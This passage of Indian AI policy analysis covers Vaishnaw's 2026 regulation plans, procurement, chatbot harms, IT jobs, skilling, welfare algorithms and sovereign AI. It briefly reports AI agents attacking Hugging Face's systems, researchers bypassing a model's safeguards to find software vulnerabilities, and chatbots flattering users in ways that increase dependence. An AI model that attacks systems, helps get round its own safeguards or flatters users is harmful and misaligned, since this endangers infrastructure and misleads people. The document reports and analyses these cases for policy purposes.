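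"Always" is an exaggeration, given his April 2023 reply to Parliament. By January 2026 he was describing a strategy that combines legislation with Indian-made technical tools whose results courts would accept, as Patel reported in *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (2026).

The statement implies that the government will set technical requirements as well as legal duties, but it leaves open which part of the government would set them. For instance, Parliament could pass a general duty to label synthetic content, and MeitY could then set the technical standard through rules. Alternatively, MeitY could extend its existing rules without new legislation.

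### What industry would have to do

Three newspapers reported Vaishnaw's other statement about design differently. Business Standard quoted him as saying that "a bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry". The New Indian Express quoted him as saying that industry "has to take the primary responsibility", and Free Press Journal that "the bulk of the responsibility has to be on industry". All three could be accurate, as he may have made the point more than once. But they could differ in meaning, since undertaking regulation could mean writing and enforcing the rules, while bearing responsibility could mean paying when something goes wrong.

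Suppose a company sells an app that can clone any voice from a short recording, and a fraudster uses it to imitate a woman's son and ask her for money. The app never checked whether the son had agreed. Vaishnaw's statement is compatible with at least three ways of dealing with the company:

| | Self-regulation | Audited codes | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the app must check consent | The company or its trade association | Industry drafts a code and the government approves it | Parliament or MeitY |
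| Who finds out whether it does | The company or its association | An independent auditor | A regulator or a court |
| What happens if it does not | Bad publicity, or expulsion from the association | Loss of a certificate and any benefits attached to it | A fine, an order to stop or compensation for the victim |

Self-regulation is closest to the approach in the Guidelines, which describe a techno-legal framework "supported by voluntary measures". MeitY has a poor record with self-regulation. In April 2023 the ministry amended the IT Rules so that self-regulatory bodies could certify which online games played for money were permissible. It never approved such a body, and in August 2025 Parliament passed a ban on these games.

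India already has something like audited codes in cybersecurity, where the government's response agency, CERT-In, keeps a list of approved auditors who test organisations' systems. An AI version would need tests that everyone accepts and a way to keep auditors honest, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one.

The February deepfake rules impose legal duties that platforms carry out at their own expense. If Vaishnaw meant duties like these, his statement adds little, because companies do most of the daily work in any regulated industry. Banks, for example, check their customers' identities.

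The government could also combine these arrangements, for instance by letting industry write a code and fining companies that ignore it. The choice matters most for companies that would rather not cooperate, because a foreign developer can decline to join an Indian association but would find it harder to ignore a statute.

Vaishnaw did not say which companies he meant by "industry". The voice app may run on a model that another firm trained, and the fraudster's call travels over a third firm's network. Free Press Journal reported that responses to the consultation would help settle what technology companies must do, so the division of work may still be negotiable.

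### Approved suppliers for government AI

Vaishnaw was more definite about the government's own use of AI. He said the government would "empanel" start-ups and companies, or put them on an approved list. Only those on the list could bid for AI projects in central and state government departments, according to Business Standard. The purpose was to ensure that departments used AI safely and within defined parameters, which the article does not specify. The New Indian Express also reported the plan but did not mention the states.

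MeitY's National e-Governance Division had already made a similar list in July. It approved six companies, including Tata Consultancy Services and the chatbot maker CoRover, for two years with an optional third, according to ANI's *MeitY Empowers 6 Firms for Government AI Mission* (2026). Public bodies can hire them directly, whereas companies approved under the October plan would still compete for each project. The reports do not say whether the new list will replace the July one.

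Procurement can work as regulation because a buyer can impose conditions without a new law. Suppose a state wants software to flag suspicious claims for subsidised food. To get on the list, a supplier might have to pass security tests, promise to report failures and let officials inspect its records. If the software then cut off families who were entitled to food, the department could withhold payment or end the contract. The government could also strike the supplier off the list. A company that depends on government work would fear that more than a modest fine, because it would lose all its public customers at once. The families would gain less, because a contract between a department and its supplier does not usually give anyone else a right to compensation.

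Most of the AI market would be outside this system. A company that sells only to consumers has no reason to join the list. The list also would not stop an official from using a free chatbot in a browser, because that involves no tender. The finance ministry separately told its staff in January 2025 not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices.

Approving companies is also a crude way to control risk, because risk depends on the system and how it is used. One supplier could build both a harmless translation tool and a welfare system that rejects eligible people. Departments would still have to test each system, and Vaishnaw does not appear to have said who would do the testing.

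A closed list can also protect established firms. In August the finance ministry's expenditure department acknowledged that bidding criteria for consultancy contracts may have restricted competition, according to Business Today's *Why the Finance Ministry wants to give homegrown firms a bigger role* (2026). AI start-ups would have the same problem if MeitY required a high turnover or a long record of public projects. With sensible criteria, the list could help start-ups, since they would prove their credentials once rather than separately to each department. The effect could be large, because ministries have sent in about 762 suggestions for using AI, according to Nadkarni.

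It is uncertain how far the plan will apply to the states. States buy goods and services under their own rules, which a central minister's announcement does not change. The central government could persuade states to use the list, or make its use a condition of the funding it gives them for AI projects.

### The IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer

A day before the speech, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission and a senior official at MeitY, argued that the United States and China should not write AI safety rules by themselves. He told the India Mobile Congress, a technology conference in New Delhi, that India and other countries must be part of the consultations on such rules, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). In late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Washington to open a channel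 for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

Shrivastava's concern is practical for India, even though an incident-reporting channel does not set rules and two rival powers have good reasons to want a private one. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so any standards their governments agreed on would shape the products Indians use, whether or not those standards took account of Indian languages and institutions.

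Shrivastava said there was a dire need for regulation and guardrails. He cited Mythos, a frontier model that Anthropic released only under tight restrictions, and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Both examples concern what the most capable systems can do, a subject missing from the reports of Vaishnaw's speech the next day.

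India would currently enter any talks with little testing of its own to draw on. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that the country had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard set of tests for comparing models. That is too strong if safety includes bias, because in 2024 researchers at IIT Bombay and elsewhere published IndiBias, which tests language models for prejudice about caste, religion and other traits. His complaint still matters for the consultation paper because auditors cannot check Indian companies against a safety code without suitable tests. Shrivastava said that the mission intended to add to its 13 safety projects after the formal establishment of the AI Safety Institute.

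### What Vaishnaw left open

The reports of the speech omit most of what a company would need to know to prepare for regulation:

- The legal form. "Regulations" could mean a new Act, an amendment to the IT Act, more rules under it or a code of practice.
- The regulator. MeitY could enforce the regulations itself, share the work with sector regulators or ask Parliament to create a new body. AIGEG has no power to punish a company.
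- Penalties. Vaishnaw gave industry the main responsibility without mentioning fines, the loss of safe harbour or compensation for victims.
- Frontier models. The reports do not say whether developers would have to test their most capable models before releasing them in India, or tell the government about dangerous failures.
- The length of the consultation. IANS reported that Vaishnaw wanted to bring stakeholders on board, but not how long they would have to respond. A large company can assign lawyers and engineers to a response within days, while a small charity may need most of a month just to work through the technical questions.

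## Psychological harm, skilling and inclusion

In his October speech, Vaishnaw named psychological harm, skilling and inclusion as well as safety and deepfakes. A rule could require a chatbot company to respond properly when a user mentions suicide. It is harder to write a rule that gets a graduate a first job or makes a model better at Santali, because both depend largely on money.

### What psychological harm could mean

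Some people come to rely on a chatbot for company, or for decisions they used to make themselves. Children use products that companies designed for adults. A person in crisis may get dangerous advice. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had given him such advice. These problems need different remedies.

In 2025 the youth organisations Youth Ki Awaaz and Youth Leaders for Active Citizenship surveyed about 500 Indians aged 13 to 35, and 57% said they used AI tools for emotional support. Both organisations work with young people who are already active online, so the national share is probably lower. The survey also measured use, not harm, and telling a chatbot about a bad day may be harmless.

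The finance ministry's economists were more worried about students. In the Economic Survey 2025-26 they warned that young people who use AI to do their reading and writing would suffer worse mental health and might permanently damage their job prospects. They cited two studies as evidence that dependence on AI contributes to "cognitive atrophy", but neither can establish a lasting decline. In the first, a small laboratory study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used ChatGPT. The second, a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, relied on 319 office workers' own impressions of how much effort they put into thinking critically when they used AI.

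*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, is a better study for this purpose. It reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam where neither group could use it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the exam as those without AI. The harm therefore depended on the product's design, which a school or a regulator can influence.

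Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. At the end, people who had used it longer each day were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested flattery as a possible cause of dependence. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering chatbot more highly and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

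OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people worldwide, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The chatbot's response could therefore matter in many conversations, although the estimate doesn't show that it made anyone suicidal.

A ban would also have drawbacks. In a 2025 trial with 210 American adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College found that a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression by 51% on average, far more than in people on a waiting list. Clinicians monitored those conversations, which nobody does for an ordinary chatbot. India's National Mental Health Survey of 2015–16 found that, depending on the disorder, 70% to 92% of people who needed treatment were not getting it, so many users have no therapist to go to instead.

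### The Indian rules that already apply

The DPDP Act comes closest to a rule on chatbots and children. Section 9 requires a parent's consent, forbids data processing likely to have a "detrimental effect" on a child's well-being, and bans tracking children's behaviour and targeting advertisements at them. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to ₹200 crore (2 billion rupees). The duties take effect in May 2027 and have exceptions for schools and health professionals, among others.

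A companion app that stores a lonely 14-year-old's secrets and uses them to keep the conversation going would probably break the well-being rule. A chatbot that stores nothing but gives one harmful answer is a harder case, because the Act regulates the use of personal data and the harm comes from the answer itself. The Act has no similar rule for adults. Parental consent is a weak safeguard in homes where several people share a phone, since a child can use a parent's account.

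India's health ministry also issued telemedicine guidelines in March 2020 that bar AI-based platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicines, and allow only registered doctors to do so. The guidelines bind doctors and the platforms that connect them with patients. A general chatbot that discusses someone's panic attacks may not count as a telemedicine platform, though it does much of what the guidelines prohibit.

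A new rule could fill these gaps even if it remains unclear whether chatbots cause loneliness. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. An Indian rule could require companies to refer users to Tele-MANAS, the government's free mental health helpline, in the language of the conversation. A regulator could check this by sending test messages in Tamil or Marathi. Parliament has cited psychological harm as a reason for legislation before, in its 2025 ban on online money games.

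A duty to prevent "dependence" would be much harder to enforce, because nobody has defined how much use is too much. A time limit could also cut off someone who talks to a chatbot at 2 a.m. because nobody else is awake.

### AI and the first job in technology

India as a whole is not very exposed to AI, because most Indians work on farms, in shops or in other manual jobs. It ranks 123rd of 149 countries for exposure, according to *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026), a study of hiring at 13 listed Indian technology companies. But the IT and outsourcing industry employs about 5.4 million people, many of whom write routine code or process documents, tasks that AI now does well.

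Indian IT companies hired 600,000 new graduates in the year to March 2022 and about 120,000 in the year to March 2025, according to figures from the staffing firm Xpheno in Business Today's *Indian IT's fresher hiring slump signals structural shift, not just slowdown* (2026). Some of the decline would have happened without AI, because the first figure is a pandemic-era peak from a year that ended eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

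The 13-company study addresses this problem by comparing companies whose work is more and less exposed to AI. Net hiring at the most exposed companies slowed from 8.3% a year to 3.1% after 2022, while hiring at engineering companies with low exposure stayed near 7.7%. This is consistent with AI reducing demand for staff. But the estimated effect across the full sample is close to zero and imprecise. It becomes statistically significant only when the analysis leaves out the less reliable data, and 13 companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

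Total employment has changed much less than graduate hiring. The five largest IT companies' combined headcount fell by 7,389 in the year to March 2026, after rising by 12,718 the year before, according to IANS's *Top IT firms' hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000*. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) shrank by 23,460, according to Outlook Business' *India Inc's fresher hiring sees steep drop amid AI adoption*, so the other four together grew by about 16,000. Infosys reportedly met its target of hiring 20,000 graduates.

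*AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider industry for the Delhi think tank ICRIER, drew on responses from 651 firms in ten cities. It found slower entry-level hiring, more demand for skilled mid-level staff and no mass job losses. Among the firms, 44% expected no major change in employment, 28% expected to grow and 27% to shrink. OpenAI, which has an interest in a reassuring answer, supported the study and helped to conceive it. The survey asked mainly about the direction of change, so it cannot show how many jobs graduates have lost. According to IANS's *India's IT sector successfully navigates GenAI transition*, the researchers said that AI alone could not explain the slowdown.

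They finished collecting responses in January 2026, and later figures are worse for graduates. In August the job site foundit reported that one in four entry-level IT jobs had disappeared within a year, according to IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026). Over the same period, demand for technology work grew by 10%, and hiring of people with seven to ten years' experience grew by 11% across all industries. Part of the change comes from banks, manufacturers and hospitals hiring technology staff whom they might once have found through an IT company. Graduates who can get those jobs are no worse off, but graduate hiring overall also fell by 10%.

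CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reported that the largest IT companies were still hiring far fewer graduates in late October, and industry experts warned of a future shortage of experienced staff. According to Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026), a white paper from IIT Madras explains the risk. Junior employees learn judgement by doing repetitive work that is worth little in itself, and AI is taking over that work. Each company can save money by leaving the training to its competitors and hiring their staff later, but if every company does this, all will run short.

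### What the World Development Report found

World Bank economists found that AI has so far displaced fewer workers in poorer countries, mainly because companies there use it less. The bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich countries. AI could make another 16.2% of jobs in poorer countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich ones.

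The World Bank reported that generative AI has already cut monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. The effect across all occupations was small, and it was stronger at multinationals' South Asian offices than at local firms. Multinationals brought India many of its best-paid office jobs, and they can move automated work between countries more easily than local firms can. The World Bank counted job listings, which fall when companies stop recruiting even if nobody loses a job.

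India has few other good jobs for these graduates. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows from the national labour force survey that employment has grown since 2018, but much of the increase was in farm self-employment and low-skilled work. Losing 100,000 graduate jobs would barely change India's employment rate, but it would close off one of the main routes into the middle class.

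### Training schemes and their results

The government already runs many AI courses. Most details below come from the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). The figures for FutureSkills PRIME, which MeitY runs with the industry association Nasscom, come from 2025 government statements.

| Scheme | What it offers | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Skilling for AI Readiness (SOAR), July 2025 | Three 15-hour modules for pupils in classes 6 to 12, and a 45-hour module for teachers | Course lengths only |
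| YUVAi, November 2022 | AI and social skills for pupils in classes 8 to 12 | Themes and age groups only |
| IndiaAI fellowships | Support for 13,500 students, from undergraduates to PhD researchers | Just over 200 fellowships by July 2025 |
| IndiaAI data and AI labs | Training labs in smaller cities | 31 open; 174 more colleges nominated |
| FutureSkills PRIME | Online courses for students and workers | About 1.86 million sign-ups and 337,000 completions |

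Fewer than one in five people who signed up for FutureSkills PRIME had finished a course, though completion rates for free online courses are often lower. Sixteen months after the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the fellowships had reached less than 2% of their target. These figures don't measure whether anyone got a better job. The school programmes may be worthwhile, but they cannot help a 22-year-old who is looking for work now.

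The performance of older schemes is a reason to ask for results before expanding the new ones. In December 2025 India's national auditor reported on Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana, the government's main short-term skills programme. Only 41% of the trainees certified under its main components had found placements. For more than 90% of participants, the bank account field in the records was empty or invalid, which makes it hard to confirm who received the money meant for trainees.

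Companies could train people themselves, but few do so on a large scale. Only 4% of the firms in the ICRIER survey had trained more than half of their staff in AI. The surveyed firms blamed cost, a shortage of good trainers and their own lack of readiness.

### A spending promise or a duty on employers

The government can cut a training scheme in the next budget, and a graduate who never gets a place usually has no legal claim, whereas under a legal duty a specified party must act or face a consequence.

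Indian law already contains two such duties. Under the Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, an employer that retrenches a worker must pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker within 45 days. The payment is small, the worker does not have to spend it on training, and managers and many supervisors are not "workers" under the Code. The fund also does not help graduates whom companies never hired, the main group AI has affected so far.

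The Apprentices Act of 1961 fits their situation better. It requires establishments with 30 or more staff to take on apprentices equal to 2.5% to 15% of their workforce. The government could raise the minimum for large IT companies, or count only apprentices who do supervised technical work. That would address the problem the IIT Madras paper implies by spreading the cost of training across competitors. But companies can also meet a quota by giving apprentices menial work, and a company under pressure could move the work abroad.

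The Economic Survey 2025-26 suggests assessing the effect on jobs before any major deployment of AI and preparing a plan for the workers affected. This could work for a state government that wants to automate its licensing offices. It is less practical for a software company whose engineers gradually adopt a coding assistant, because no single decision replaces anyone. The survey also proposes "earn-and-learn" placements from class 11, with credit towards a degree and incentives for employers to take part. An education ministry could start these without an AI law.

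### Language, disability and informal work

Bhashini, the government's translation and speech service, supports more than 36 languages, according to the Press Information Bureau, compared with the 22 listed in the Constitution. People have downloaded it about 1.2 million times, but this understates its use because more than 450 organisations build it into their own services. It is hard to judge quality from a list of supported languages. When OpenAI tested models on 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages in November 2025, the best scored about 35%. OpenAI had chosen questions that its own models got wrong, and newer models probably do better, so the score is a poor guide to everyday performance. A department could set its own standard, such as requiring a pension chatbot to answer as accurately in Odia as in English before it opens to the public.

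Disabled people have won stronger rights through the courts. In 2023 a bank's identity check required Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, to blink at a camera, which Prasun could not do. Prasun and other survivors petitioned the Supreme Court, which held in April 2025 that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life. The court issued 20 directions, including one that customers must be able to prove they are present in ways other than blinking. The ruling applies whether or not a company calls its software AI.

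Informal workers have different needs from office staff. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025) puts their number in India at 490 million and criticises most debate about AI for focusing on office staff. According to Dawn, a joint study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank found that workers whom AI could help often lack reliable internet, while those whom it could replace are usually online already. The losses may therefore come before the gains. Regulation can do little to improve internet access in villages, but it can protect gig workers from harm caused by software. A 2025 Karnataka law requires platforms to explain how their automated systems affect gig workers, and to give reasons and 14 days' notice before dismissing one.

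### A ration card in Telangana

Automated exclusion has already deprived poor Indians of food. The southern state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika, which links records from many government databases to decide who qualifies for benefits. Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi investigated it for Al Jazeera in *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024).

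Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her family's subsidised food because the system recorded her husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner. It had wrongly matched him to another man with a similar name. Officials trusted the record over her word, and she got her ration card back only after going to court.

Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled about 1.86 million ration cards without notice, though not all because of the software. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. By July officials had processed 205,734 requests for review and found 15,471 families eligible, or 7.5%. That figure covers only people who applied for a review, so it is not an error rate for the whole system, but thousands of families went without food they were entitled to.

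The DPDP Act would only partly help Bee. From May 2027, anyone who uses personal data to make a decision about a person must ensure that the data is accurate and complete. But the Act gives people a right to correct their data only where they consented to its use, and the state can process data for welfare without consent. A rule suited to her case would require notice before a benefit stops, with the specific reason ("you own this car"), and would continue the benefit until an official with the power to overrule the software had made a decision. This costs the state a few hundred rupees for each extra month it feeds a car owner, but it could keep a poor family from going hungry because of an error.

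### Whether these aims belong in an AI law

Supporters of a single AI law can point to products that no sector regulator covers, such as companion chatbots. The same matching software can also lead to someone being refused a ration card, a scholarship or a pension, so a general right to notice and human review would protect people in all three cases. Without that right, victims have to win the same argument separately in each field, and most cannot afford a lawyer.

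The opposing argument is that harms from AI are usually older problems that software has sped up. Bee would have needed a fair welfare procedure just as much if a clerk had confused the two men. The Reserve Bank already requires banks to give rejected loan applicants the main reasons in writing. Labour inspectors know workplaces, and the states, which run most schools and welfare offices, can adapt rules to local conditions. The World Bank likewise advised governments to begin with voluntary standards and apply existing laws where the standards fail.

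This argument is convincing for skilling. An AI law could not create trainers or jobs, and an employer's duty to train would be easier to enforce under the labour codes, which already have inspectors and penalties. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because the existing rules protect children's data and regulate doctors but do not cover an adult in crisis. For automated decisions, it is partly convincing. Welfare law could have protected Bee, but the state rechecked its cancellations only when the Supreme Court made it do so, and a short general rule would cover departments where no scandal has yet occurred.

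Language access depends mostly on procurement and public spending, although a law could forbid a department from offering a service only through software its users cannot understand. If Parliament only listed "inclusion" among the aims of an AI Act, a court might use the word to interpret other sections, but a family that lost its rations could not enforce it.

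## Control over models, data and computing power

In his speech of 8 October, Vaishnaw also promised more computing power. The government had floated proposals for another 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, and would guarantee their use for up to five years, as Aryan (2026) reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*. The government was also exploring Indian-made chips for inference, the running of a model after it has been trained.

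Regulation and self-reliance came up together because foreign companies make most of the leading models that Indians use. India can regulate those companies, but governments have little leverage over suppliers they cannot replace. A supplier's own government can also restrict access. In June 2026, the United States ordered an American developer to cut off foreign users of its two newest models.

Indian officials call the remedy "sovereign AI", which generally means AI that a country controls well enough that outsiders cannot switch it off. The government has no official definition of the term. IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026) cites an analysis of 55 central government documents that found neither a definition nor criteria. In March, MeitY pointed departments with sensitive work towards "sovereign cloud providers" without saying what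 makes a provider sovereign.

### What officials said in October

On 23 October, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks called for a law, and he also discussed chips. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, covered the planned law together with Indian semiconductor projects due by 2028. A week after Vaishnaw's remarks, MeitY launched its DEPA handbook on training models with protected Indian data, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

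Press reports of Vaishnaw's two October speeches do not quote him on open source or on data leaving India, though both come up often in Indian arguments about sovereign AI. He had warned earlier, in March 2025, that open models might become closed.

On 17 November Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, which sells an alternative to foreign AI systems, warned that queries to those systems leave the country and help to train models abroad. He compared this to colonial India exporting cotton and importing cloth, and said the country could become a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). His account of what happens to queries is accurate for many consumer chatbots, whose makers may train on conversations unless the user opts out. It is less true of services under business contracts, which usually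 forbid such training, and some foreign models now run inside India.

### Four kinds of control

Arguments about sovereign AI often mix up four things:

- Storage: the country where the data is kept.
- Processing: the country where the model runs when it answers a request.
- Ownership: who holds the rights to the model and can change or retire it.
- Continuity: who can switch the service off.

By October 2026, an Indian bank could use Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to summarise loan files without sending them abroad. Amazon's Bedrock service has an Indian access point for Claude and handles requests sent through it at data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026). Requests can move between the two cities but cannot leave India. OpenAI's models are available in the same way.

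The bank therefore controls where processing happens and probably where data is stored, but it should check what happens to the logs. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A bank's contract would need to name the country where such copies are kept. Data in Mumbai can still fall under American law, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever it is stored.

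The bank does not own the model, so it cannot inspect the parameters or keep an old version after Anthropic retires it. The bank also has no assurance of continued service, because Anthropic, Amazon or the US government could end it.

### The American restriction of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

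In a letter on 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The US government did not publish the letter at the time, but Bloomberg did four days later, as the Harvard Law Review notes. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

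The words "transfer (in-country)" matter most for the bank. In American export law they refer to a change of user or use within one foreign country, so a model hosted on a server in Mumbai would still have been subject to that law. Lutnick also treated remote access to a model as controlled by the law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that they might need to check the nationality of their AI users.

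The order, which was unrelated to India, followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that weaker public models could find the same flaws, though it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It also added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of the company's tests.

Lutnick ended the restriction with two more letters. The first, on 26 June, dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the organisations that regained access as American. The second, on 30 June, withdrew the requirement for both models and all users, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5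 became available again worldwide on 1 July, though customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore each platform. Indian organisations did not automatically get access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still choosing its partners in coordination with the US government.

The direct damage in India was probably small. Fable 5 was three days old when it became unavailable, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Americans lost access too, although some Indian coverage implied that only foreigners did. Losing Mythos was more serious for India because the model was used to find security flaws. Even before June, access to an earlier version had been limited to a few American companies, and India was asking to be included, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access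 Limits* (2026).

The restriction no longer applies, but the US government could impose a similar one. Mayer Brown's lawyers called the order unprecedented and pointed out that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An American customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, raised questions about what the action meant for other AI companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January, would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over cloud access.

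### Rules on sending data abroad

India has no general rule that personal data must stay in the country. Under the DPDP Act, companies will be free to send data abroad from May 2027, except to countries the government restricts. The law's first draft, from 2018, would have required companies to keep a copy of most personal data in India.

The rules the government issued in November 2025 let it set conditions on making Indians' personal data available to a foreign state or its agencies. Those conditions could conflict with an American demand under the CLOUD Act. The government can also designate large companies as "significant data fiduciaries" and, on a committee's advice, order them to keep specified kinds of personal data in India. Either power could affect a foreign chatbot company without any new AI law. But India's data protection law covers only personal data, so it would not stop an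 engineer from pasting a factory's confidential designs into a foreign chatbot.

Sector rules are stricter, and the DPDP Act leaves them in place:

- Payments. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank has required payment companies to store their transaction data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must then delete the foreign copy within a day.
- Securities. SEBI's 2023 framework for cloud computing requires the firms it supervises to store and process data in India, with an exception for foreign investors.
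- Insurance. Insurers must keep their records of Indian policies and claims in India.

The Reserve Bank has enforced its rule against large foreign companies. In July 2021 it barred Mastercard from signing up new Indian customers because the company had not complied. It lifted the ban eleven months later, once satisfied that Mastercard had complied.

For the bank with the loan files, running Claude in Mumbai avoids most of these problems. But the rules deal with where data is, and Lutnick's order showed that a service can stop even when the data never moves. The closest existing safeguard is the Reserve Bank's 2023 directions on outsourcing IT, which require banks to plan for a supplier's failure or exit. A plan to move to another American model would formally meet that requirement but could still fail if Washington restricted several models at once.

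### Running open-weight models in India

An open-weight model gives the bank more control because the bank can download the parameters, run them on servers in India and train the model further on its own documents. The developer never sees the bank's requests and cannot switch the copy off. Vaishnaw endorsed this approach in January 2025, when he said India would host the Chinese model DeepSeek on its own servers.

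According to Open Source For You, a senior MeitY official told a news agency after the June restriction that India would rely on open-source and Indian models, which were already "60-70-80 per cent capable" compared with the best foreign ones. A single percentage cannot describe this gap, because a model may translate a pension notice as well as the leading system but be far worse at finding a flaw in banking software.

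The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Competition Commission survey in which 76% of Indian start-ups built their applications on open-source technologies. These technologies include ordinary software as well as AI models, so the share of start-ups that could do without foreign AI services is probably lower.

Vaishnaw warned in March 2025 that models that are open today may not remain so, citing OpenAI's move to closed models, according to Outlook Business' *What Is Open-Source Today May Not Remain So Tomorrow*. Amit Shukla, a foreign ministry official speaking in a personal capacity, said in May 2026 that open models would "plateau very soon", according to ThePrint's *Indian AI firms staring at a structural trap* (2026). He argued that companies will not keep spending billions of dollars on models and then giving them away.

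This has not happened so far. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still only months behind the closed ones. If it does happen, the bank will have time to react, because nobody can recall a model the bank has already downloaded. The model would fall behind, however. That matters little for summarising loan files, but a great deal for defending against attackers who use newer systems.

Open weights also don't give a country control over much of what it might want to control. Shaastra, an IIT Madras magazine, quotes Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who heads the government-backed BharatGen project, as saying India must control "the data, the architecture, the training process" and the values a model learns. A company that downloads a finished model chose none of these. It can change the model's behaviour with further training, but it cannot easily find out everything the original developer built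 into it.

### Indian foundation models

The government chose Sarvam from 67 proposals to build the first foundation model under the IndiaAI Mission, according to IANS's *India’s sovereign AI model strategy delivering results*. A foundation model is a large general model that others can adapt. In early 2026, Sarvam launched one with 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and released it for anyone to download. BharatGen, led by IIT Bombay, has built a smaller model for Indian languages.

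Officials have described these models very differently. In January Vaishnaw expected India to do most of its AI work on home-grown models within a year, according to Business Today's *India to run most AI work on sovereign models within a year* (2026). In February he said they had matched the big global models on every measure, according to ThePrint's *Sovereign AI models available at summit, huge response to event* (2026). The MeitY official's estimate of 60% to 80% came four months later. Raghavan's speech in November supports the more modest view. He said Sarvam would soon launch a trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity and biology, because smaller models cannot do that work. He also complained that people take pride in India being ChatGPT's largest user, and such heavy use is hard to reconcile with Vaishnaw's January forecast.

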